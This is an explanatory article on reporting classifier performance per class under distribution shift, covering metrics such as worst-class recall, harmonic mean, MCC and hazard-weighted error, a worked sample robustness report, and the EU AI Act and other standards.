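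Ranking the CIFAR-10 models by the penalised score moved Augustin2020 from second place to fifth because its class scores differed most. Wu2020, whose class scores differed least, rose from 16th to 14th. But Wu2020 is less robust than Augustin2020 in every class, with scores from 0.05 to 0.16 against 0.22 to 0.65. The penalised score can also fall when a class improves. If all ten classes score 0.30 and one rises to 0.90, the penalised score falls from 0.30 to 0.06.

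Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes. This holds when the differences are measured by the disparity index, partly because the gap between classes can't be large when all of a model's scores are near zero. The Gini coefficient, which measures differences relative to the mean, suggests the opposite. It is 0.105 for the CIFAR-10 model with the highest average score and 0.327 for a model with an average of 0.126. Whether robustness and equal treatment conflict therefore depends on the summary number used.

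The label sets that Sharma and Dutta tested in August 2026 should contain the true label 90% of the time if new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. But this guarantee is also an average, so it does not protect each class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a system could leave the true label out of every set for 100 classes and still reach 90%.

The sketches came from a different source than the photographs used to set the threshold, so the guarantee no longer applied. When the model's first guess was right, the set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when it was wrong. Classes that the model usually recognised therefore kept overall coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, fairly high. Sharma and Dutta tried several remedies, with these results for CLIP:

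| Method | Overall coverage | Worst-class coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Adjustment using unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One threshold per class, from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

The unlabelled sketches didn't solve the problem, though the overall figure alone would make it look almost solved. Raising the target to 99.9% didn't solve it either. Coverage of the worst class rose to just 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but 10% to 13% of classes still had lower coverage than chance could explain.

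### When the lowest score is harmless, noisy or zero

The class with the largest loss may not be a dangerous one. If dermatofibroma, which is benign, loses 40 points and melanoma loses 35, the worst-class loss is 40 points and melanoma's loss goes unreported. Reporting the largest loss among only the safety-critical classes avoids this, but someone first has to decide which classes those are.

Chance also affects the extremes more than the average. Suppose a repair has no real effect on any class but randomly changes one in ten answers from right to wrong and another one in ten from wrong to right. With 100 classes of 100 images each, the largest loss will typically be about 11 points. The 52-point loss in Song and colleagues' study is far larger, but the smallest worst-class losses on CIFAR-100, between 9 and 12 points, could be mostly noise. Du and Wu left out a popular dataset of 8,142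 species because it has only three test images per class. A tester can check whether chance could explain any minimum by running a simulation like Sharma and Dutta's.

When a task is hard enough, the minimum is zero for every method and can't be used to rank them. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, J. et al., 2026) compared eight training methods on data with uneven class sizes, in which 20% or 40% of the training labels were wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and was the hardest of the three datasets, worst-class recall was zero for every method at both noise levels. Macro-F1 still separated the methods, ranging from 0.05% to 16.6% at 20% noise. On CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, seven methods had a worst-class recall of zero and the other had 0.33%, a difference that a single correct image in one of three runs would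 produce.

Averaging over a group of weak classes keeps more information. Akhtar and colleagues also report mean recall for the rarest third of classes. On Tiny ImageNet with 20% wrong labels, their method had the highest macro-F1, but its mean recall for these classes was only 1.7%, compared with 3.6% for an older method.

The harmonic mean can also separate methods whose lowest recall is zero, provided each zero is replaced with a small positive number. Without that replacement, both the harmonic and the geometric mean are zero if any class has a recall of zero. Du and Wu used 0.001. In their test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, six existing methods all had a lowest recall of zero, but their harmonic means ranged from 1.3% to 21.8%. These values imply that the best of the six failed completely on at most two classes, whereas ordinary training did so on more than 30. The ranking is informative,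 but the figures depend heavily on the replacement value. If one class in ten has a recall of zero and the others have 0.90, the harmonic mean is about 0.01 with a replacement of 0.001 and about 0.001 with a replacement of 0.0001.

### Correlation and cost

Many researchers recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced data because it uses the whole confusion matrix. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) gives a common version for several classes:

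MCC = (n × correct items − Σ r_k c_k) / √[(n² − Σ c_k²)(n² − Σ r_k²)]

Here n is the number of test items, r_k is the number that belong to class k, and c_k is the number that the system assigns to that class. The sum Σ r_k c_k corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that guesses scores about 0.

If all ten classes are the same size and the errors spread evenly, the collapse lowers the MCC from 0.889 to 0.803, about as much as it lowers macro-F1. But in the original example, where the critical class has 50 items and the others have 1,000 each, the MCC falls only from 0.888 to 0.883. The formula counts items rather than classes, so for a rare critical class the MCC is hardly better than accuracy. Anyone who reports the MCC also has to say which version they used. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass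 Classification* (2025) describes several, including an average of the coefficients for each class and a pooled version that rises and falls in proportion to accuracy.

None of these numbers considers how much harm a missed item can do. A hazard-weighted average does, by giving each class k a weight w_k:

weighted error = Σ w_k (1 − R_k) / Σ w_k

If the critical class has a weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the collapse raises the weighted error from 0.10 to 0.52, compared with 0.18 under equal weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same formula for the fields of a document and warns that many correct low-risk fields can still dilute one critical error. Changes in the recall of two critical classes can also offset each other. If pedestrians and cyclists have the same weight, and recall falls by 30 points for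 pedestrians and rises by 30 points for cyclists, the weighted error doesn't change.

Weighting can change a ranking considerably. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether 32 machine respondents change their decisions in response to a speaker's voice when they should. Their rankings by accuracy and by severity-weighted risk had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. For two classes, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) proposes a weighted accuracy that compares the cost of a system's errors with the highest possible cost. It equals ordinary accuracy when both kinds of error have the same cost. Results from tests with different class proportions are comparable only after the weights are adjusted.

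Another option is to measure only the severe cases. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports recall for near misses and collisions together, and the share of total failure cost that the system detects in advance. Both figures can stay high even when the system fails on one of the severe classes. Suppose a test contains 100 near misses with a cost of 5 each and 10 collisions with a cost of 10 each. A system that detects every near miss but no collisions has a recall of 0.91 for severe cases and detects 83% of the total cost.

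### Why people still need one number

A table of 43 recalls doesn't rank two models unless one of them is better in every class. Developers have to choose between models, often automatically and many times during training, and benchmarks have to rank entries. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck point out that even two scores, precision and recall, often lead to different rankings, so a single ranking requires a compromise. They conclude that the best compromise is rarely F1.

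Collot and colleagues show how the purpose can determine the number. They need judges that compare how often different language models violate a policy. If a judge has the same recall and false-alarm rate for every model, then

measured difference = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true difference

The factor in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B, the two judges from the earlier comparison. If two models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, Judge A will measure a difference of about 6 points and Judge B about 5. With two classes, balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. It ranks Judge A higher, by 0.81 to 0.75, whereas macro-F1 ranks Judge B higher.

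Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that best ranked the models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew recall and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the gaps between the metrics may be different for realistic judges. The argument from the formula is stronger, but it applies to comparing violation rates. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a team that wants to block as many violations as possible may need a different number. They also advise checking the confusion matrix and each class's error rates, and warn that rare classes can make balanced accuracy unstable when there are many classes.

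In a robustness test with dozens of classes, a collapse in one class changes balanced accuracy too little for it to be the best choice. The harmonic mean and the tail loss react more strongly, and both retain more information than the minimum when several classes are weak. If people have agreed on how to weight the harm from different errors, a weighted error better reflects what matters. A developer can rank models by any of these numbers, but the ranking alone can miss a large loss in one class. Song and colleagues chose each repaired model by two overall figures, and some of the chosen models had lost 25 points or more in one class.

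The class results can therefore determine whether the top-ranked model is acceptable. In a medical test where about 70% of the cases belong to the lowest grade, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports macro-F1 and accuracy but uses the miss rate for the critical classes as its main safety measure. A separate critical error rate also counts confusions between two critical classes. Both rates pool the critical classes, so a reader still needs the recall of each one.

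## What should a per-class report contain, and what loss should fail the test?

A loss of 19 points in one class is a failure only if someone has set a limit on acceptable loss, and people accept a loss more easily once they have seen it. A tester should therefore write down the most important decisions, including that limit, before running the system.

### The procedure

The tester first names the safety-critical classes and sets a floor for each, which is the lowest recall allowed in any test condition. Each class also needs a limit on false alarms, because recall does not measure them. The test plan should also list the conditions, their severities and the number of items needed from each critical class.

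Next, the tester freezes the model and its decision thresholds, the confidence levels at which it assigns a class. If the tester tuned a threshold on the foggy test images, the results wouldn't apply to the deployed car, because no one retunes its thresholds when fog comes in. If the product switches thresholds automatically, for instance at night, the test should include the switching.

The tester then runs the system on clean and corrupted versions of the same items, if corruption can produce the shift. If the shifted items come from another place or season, the report should give the mix of classes in both sets. The test must also corrupt the input to every component that would receive corrupted input in use. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) tested a two-stage system for finding damage in photographs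 of maize fields. They corrupted only the first stage's images, so the second stage's F1 for drought was 0.805 in every condition. They explain that this stability comes from the pipeline's design and is little evidence of the model's robustness.

The tester fills in one row for each class and condition, including the classes that aren't critical, and states how many items of each class were left out and why. Images rejected as too blurred may be the ones on which the system would have failed. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises testers to keep unusual images if they would occur in use. It also recommends using a test set only once, on the finished system, because repeatedly adjusting a system to the same test makes the results too optimistic.

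### A sample report

In an invented example, a classifier sorts regions of street images into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and background. The tester runs it on 2,460 regions in clear images, and on the same regions with either heavy artificial fog or strong sensor noise added. Recall must be at least 0.85 for pedestrians and for cyclists, and the classifier may give either label to at most 5% of the background regions.

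| Class | Condition | Support | Recall, clean | Recall, shifted | 95% interval, shifted | Change (points) | Precision, clean / shifted | Missed, clean / shifted | Main wrong label, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Fog | 400 | 0.940 | 0.750 | 0.71 to 0.79 | −19.0 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 24 / 100 | Background (80) |
| Pedestrian | Noise | 400 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.95 to 0.98 | +3.0 | 0.91 / 0.60 | 24 / 12 | Background (8) |
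| Cyclist | Fog | 60 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.57 to 0.80 | −20.0 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 6 / 18 | Pedestrian (12) |
| Cyclist | Noise | 60 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.70 to 0.89 | −8.3 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 6 / 11 | Pedestrian (9) |
| Vehicle | Fog | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.92 to 0.95 | −2.2 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 40 / 62 | Background (60) |
| Vehicle | Noise | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.92 to 0.95 | −2.0 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 40 / 60 | Background (38) |
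| Background | Fog | 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.980 | 0.97 to 0.99 | +5.0 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 70 / 20 | Vehicle (10) |
| Background | Noise | 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.740 | 0.71 to 0.77 | −19.0 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 70 / 260 | Pedestrian (230) |

The first row shows that in heavy fog, the system found 300 of 400 pedestrians, 76 fewer than in clear images. It labelled 80 of the 100 it missed as background. Recall fell by 19 points to 0.75 (between 0.71 and 0.79, allowing for chance). This is below the floor of 0.85, so the system fails. Precision rose slightly, so someone who checked only the regions labelled "pedestrian" would not have noticed the problem.

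Under noise, recall for pedestrians rose to 0.97, but the last row shows that the system also labelled 230 background regions as pedestrians and 6 as cyclists. Together these are 23.6% of the background, far above the limit of 5%, and a car using this system would often brake for an empty road.

The result for cyclists under noise is undecided because the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.89 and includes the floor. A class passes only if its whole interval lies above its floor, so cyclists have not passed. With only 60 cyclists in the test, the system would have to find at least 57 to pass. It found 54 in clear images, so it would not have passed even without noise. The tester should have collected more examples of cyclists before the test, and they are still needed to settle the result.

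Macro-F1 falls from 0.912 in clear images to 0.853 in fog and 0.837 with noise. Noise is the worse condition by macro-F1, even though the system missed 100 pedestrians in fog and only 12 with noise.

### Points, ratios and signs

Falls in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.20 to 0.10 are both 10 points, but the first is a relative loss of about 11% and the second is 50%.

| | From 0.90 to 0.80 | From 0.20 to 0.10 |
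|---|---|---|
| Change in recall, points | −10 | −10 |
| Change in recall, relative | −11% | −50% |
| Change in missed items, relative | +100% | +12.5% |
| Additional misses per 1,000 items | 100 | 100 |

The second loss looks worse in relative recall and the first looks worse in relative misses, so an author can make either class look like the problem by choosing between the two measures. Points are best for the main column because they are proportional to the number of additional items missed. The clean and shifted recalls should appear beside them, since a class with a clean recall of 0.20 would fail any sensible floor before the shift.

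The report should also show whether each class's recall rose or fell. Mahin and colleagues counted every gain as zero, which hid how gains in some classes offset losses in others in fog. Clipping the gains this way also makes random variation look like a loss. Suppose the model's true recall is unchanged, but chance moves each class's measured recall up or down with a standard deviation of 4 points. The signed changes would average about zero, but the clipped changes would average a loss of about 1.6 points because the gains would no longer cancel the losses.

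Gains can also help explain losses. In the sample report, recall for background rose by 5 points in fog while recall for pedestrians fell by 19, because the system labelled more regions of every kind as background. Measures such as the worst-class loss and the tail loss use clipped values for good reason, but a reader can clip signed changes and can't recover the signs from clipped values.

### Severity levels and long lists of classes

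Averaging recall over severities can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose recall for pedestrians is 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60 at five increasing levels of fog. The mean is 0.858, just above a floor of 0.85, but at the highest level the system misses four in ten pedestrians. The floor should apply to each severity separately. Reporting the level at which a class first drops below its floor also helps, because an operator can then keep the vehicle off the road in such fog.

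The worst severity is a fair test only if the system has to work at that severity and people could still recognise the objects. Before the test, the tester should decide whether both conditions hold and describe the severities in terms an operator can check, such as visibility in metres.

With hundreds of classes, the full table no longer fits on a page. A thousand classes in 75 conditions make 75,000 rows, which is too much to read but a small file to publish, and the confusion matrices can go with it. The printed report can then show every critical class, whatever its result, followed by the classes with the largest losses and gains. The other classes can appear as counts. For a system with 200 classes in one condition, the summary might look like this:

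| Change in recall | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Fell by more than 20 points | 6 |
| Fell by 10 to 20 points | 17 |
| Fell by 2 to 10 points | 71 |
| Changed by less than 2 points | 58 |
| Rose by 2 points or more | 34 |
| Untested (too few items) | 14 |
| Total | 200 |

The counts have to add up to the number of classes the system can assign. Otherwise, classes without test items disappear from the report.

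### A study that reports classes only on clean images

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers that tell powered wheelchairs from manual ones, so that an automated vehicle can prepare for boarding. A mistake could start a boarding or securing procedure that doesn't suit the chair. The test set has 147 photographs of manual chairs and 47 of powered ones. The paper gives recall for each class on clean photographs, but its tables give only macro-F1 on blurred ones.

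The best model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had a clean recall of 0.948 for manual chairs and 0.837 for powered ones. Under the strongest blur, its macro-F1 fell from 0.892 to 0.598. Very different results could produce a score of about 0.60:

| | Possible result A | Possible result B |
|---|---|---|
| Powered chairs recognised (of 47) | 10 | 35 |
| Manual chairs recognised (of 147) | 142 | 87 |
| Recall, powered | 0.21 | 0.74 |
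| Recall, manual | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In result A, the model fails to recognise most powered chairs. In result B, it still recognises most of them but mistakes many manual chairs for powered ones. A vehicle designer would need to know which happened. EfficientNet-B0, another of the four models, scored 0.476 under the same blur, not far above the 0.431 that a classifier would get by labelling every chair "manual". This suggests that it recognised few powered chairs, but other combinations of errors give the same score.

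The study also let each model set aside the photographs on which it was least confident. When ConvNeXt-Tiny set aside 30% of the photographs, its accuracy was 98.0% on the rest, compared with 92.1% on the full set. The higher figure doesn't show whether the model set aside powered chairs more often than manual ones. If it did, users of powered chairs would more often have to wait for a person to confirm the chair type. A report on such a system should therefore also give the share of each class that the model set aside.

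Ahmed and colleagues describe their blur unusually well, because they specify whether they applied it before or after shrinking the image. Without this detail, "blur of 4 pixels" would be ambiguous, since reducing an image from 640 to 224 pixels also shrinks a 4-pixel blur to about 1.4 pixels. The order made a large difference. A blur of 4 pixels lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's macro-F1 to 0.756 when applied before shrinking, but to 0.598 when applied after.

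The paper also reports removing 75 test images after an audit, because their "powered" labels conflicted with the source dataset's description of its wheelchairs. This is more than the 47 powered chairs that remain, so readers need to know about it. The paper announces a release of the images, labels and trained models, which would be enough to calculate the missing recalls.

A summary can also leave out the class that matters most. The abstract of the crash-injury study by Li and colleagues highlights macro-F1, balanced accuracy and recall for minor injuries, but omits recall for moderate or worse injuries, which is close to zero, judging by the published averages.

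### Choosing the critical classes

To choose the critical classes, a tester has to judge how serious the harm from an error could be and whether anything later in the process is likely to prevent it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, uses similar criteria for hazards: the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises (exposure) and how well the people involved can still avoid it (controllability).

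In the maize system, the chance of recovering from an error depends on the type of error. Insurers use maize photographs to decide whether to pay a farmer. If the system flags a healthy field, an agronomist reviews it and corrects the mistake. If it misses real damage, the farmer gets nothing, and according to Hagbe and colleagues this can't be reversed once the period for assessing the claim has ended.

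Recovery is harder to judge for a car. A camera that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them a tenth of a second later, or a radar may. But these chances aren't independent, because fog that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next. A tester shouldn't remove a class from the critical list just because it has a backup, if that backup may fail under the same conditions.

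Exposure is the most contentious of the three criteria. If one in 1,000 people on a route uses a wheelchair, missing all of them adds little to the expected number of accidents, but each wheelchair user faces far greater danger than other pedestrians. Exposure helps estimate total harm and decide how to spend a testing budget, but it is a poor reason to accept lower recall for a small group.

Grouping classes before setting a recall floor can leave one of them unprotected. Hagbe and colleagues require a recall of 0.95 for "damaged" fields, which include drought and weeds. Drought makes up about a fifth of the damaged fields in their test. If all the misses the floor allows were drought fields, recall for drought would be only about 0.75. An insurer who cares about drought needs a separate floor for it.

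### Setting the floor

One way to set a floor is to work backwards from the harm that people are willing to tolerate. Suppose an operator accepts at most one undetected pedestrian per 2,000 encounters, and a radar catches 99% of the people that the camera misses. The camera can then miss 100 of the 2,000, since the radar would catch all but one of them. This gives

2,000 × (1 − R) × 0.01 ≤ 1, so R ≥ 0.95

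If the radar catches only 90% of the people the camera misses in fog, the same limit requires a camera recall of 0.995. The floor is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about the radar, which also needs testing under the same conditions.

Often no one knows these numbers. Hagbe and colleagues did not calculate their threshold of 0.95. They chose it as a cautious limit of five missed cases per 100, and they note that other operators may choose differently. A test can instead require at least the recall of whatever the system will replace, such as an earlier version or a human inspector, measured on the same items. This is easier to justify than a round number, but it carries over the old system's weaknesses.

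A test needs a limit on the loss in recall even if it also sets a floor for recall. A class whose recall falls from 0.99 to 0.91 still meets a floor of 0.90, but the system now misses nine in 100 items of that class instead of one, which points to a lack of robustness. A class whose recall goes from 0.89 to 0.88 fails the floor although the shift did almost no harm, which suggests that the system was too weak from the start.

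The same limit on points lost won't suit every class. A reasonable rule is that the system fails unless the test shows that each critical class meets its floor in every planned condition. A collapse in a critical class should count as a failure even if the floor was set so low that the class still meets it. A smaller loss that doubles the number of misses should at least lead to an investigation before release. Other classes may have looser limits, but a collapse there also needs an explanation, because the tester may have misjudged which classes are critical.

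### When higher recall means more false alarms

A system may meet such floors simply by raising more alarms. The first stage of the maize system decides whether a field is healthy or damaged. After each round of training, Hagbe and colleagues looked for thresholds at which recall was at least 0.95 for damaged fields and at least 0.40 for healthy ones, so up to 60% of healthy fields could be flagged as damaged. They then kept the version with the highest precision for damaged fields. These floors guided the choice of model but weren't part of the function that training minimised.

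They later tried several thresholds on 3,571 photographs that they had not used for training:

| Threshold | Recall, damaged | Recall, healthy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.095 | 0.515 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.424 | 0.730 |
| 0.6 | 0.929 | 0.650 | 0.804 |
| 0.7 | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.795 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives the highest macro-F1 but doesn't meet the floor. Lowering it to 0.5 finds about 118 more damaged fields and flags about 216 more healthy ones, or nearly two false alarms for each additional detection. Lowering it further to 0.3 adds about five false alarms for each additional detection. When an agronomist checks every alarm, two false alarms may be acceptable if they prevent a farmer from losing a payment. In a car, false alarms can be dangerous, because needless braking can cause a collision and drivers may stop trusting the system.

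The robustness test is the strongest evidence for the critics. Hagbe and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 and changed the images in a separate test set. They compared the two-stage system with a single model that had no recall floor.

| | Two-stage, damaged | Two-stage, healthy | Single model, damaged | Single model, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.969 | 0.455 | 0.912 | 0.722 |
| Blur and changed colours | 0.987 | 0.295 | 0.944 | 0.468 |
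| Sensor noise | 0.997 | 0.110 | 0.973 | 0.316 |

Recall for damaged fields rose with noise in both systems because they labelled more healthy fields as damaged. The single model would have failed the 0.95 recall floor on clean images and passed it with sensor noise. With noise, the two-stage system flagged 89% of the healthy fields, so the insurer could learn almost nothing from its alarms. Macro-F1 did reflect this failure, as one would expect with only two classes. For the two-stage system, it fell from about 0.74 to 0.53, calculated from the published recalls and class sizes.

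A minimum for one class is therefore unsafe on its own. If Hagbe and colleagues had also applied their minimum of 0.40 for healthy fields to the corrupted images, the two-stage system would have failed with both kinds of corruption. Sometimes no threshold meets every limit. None of the thresholds they tried gave a recall of both 0.95 for damaged fields and 0.65 for healthy ones, so an insurer who needs both would need a better model or better photographs. Lowering a limit after the test would defeat the test's purpose.

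### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring pass marks but doesn't require results by class. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in some regulated products. *Article 9* (European Commission edition) requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling them, and to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard, as well as the overall risk, is acceptable. If a missed diagnosis is one of the hazards, a provider can hardly judge its risk from an average over all diagnoses.

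The Act doesn't name a metric, however. *Article 15* of the same edition, in its text from before the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. *Article 13* adds that the instructions must describe circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. These groups aren't the same as a classifier's classes, so a provider could report accuracy by patient age without giving recall for melanoma. *Annex IV*, also in its text from before the amendments, requires providers to explain why their metrics suit the system. A provider who relied on macro-F1 alone might find this difficult, but these provisions don't expressly forbid doing so.

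The obligations have also been postponed. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Most of these rules won't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

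Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but the relevant ones are still drafts. *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the European standards body CEN, covers the evaluation of computer vision, including precision, recall and F1. It recommends test data with a suitable balance of classes and conditions, and says the potential consequences of errors should influence the choice of metrics. But it describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements" and leaves robustness to a separate standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft of that standard for January 2027 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Work on a further part, about accuracy, began only in August 2026, according to DIN's project page for the same framework. It is not yet clear whether the final versions will require results by class under shift.

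US rules for pathology software came closer in 2021, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product that uses AI. Homeyer and colleagues explain that the FDA expected developers to report performance separately by medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanner type. Medical characteristics can include the type of disease, and a different scanner is a real distribution shift. But a developer could report diseases in one table and scanners in another, and a failure that affects one disease on one scanner would then be averaged with better results in both. Homeyer and colleagues also found that neither US nor EU rules specified how to meet such requirements or check that a developer had met them.

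For road vehicles, ISO 26262 rates hazards of the whole vehicle rather than a classifier's errors on each class. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera missing pedestrians in fog, but developers set their own acceptance criteria. A table of results by class and condition would be useful evidence under both standards.

Model cards are short descriptions that many developers voluntarily publish with their models. The 2019 proposal that introduced them recommends breaking results down by group of people, by equipment such as the camera, and by environment such as the lighting, separately and in combination. Developers who add the output classes to that breakdown will have most of the per-class table.
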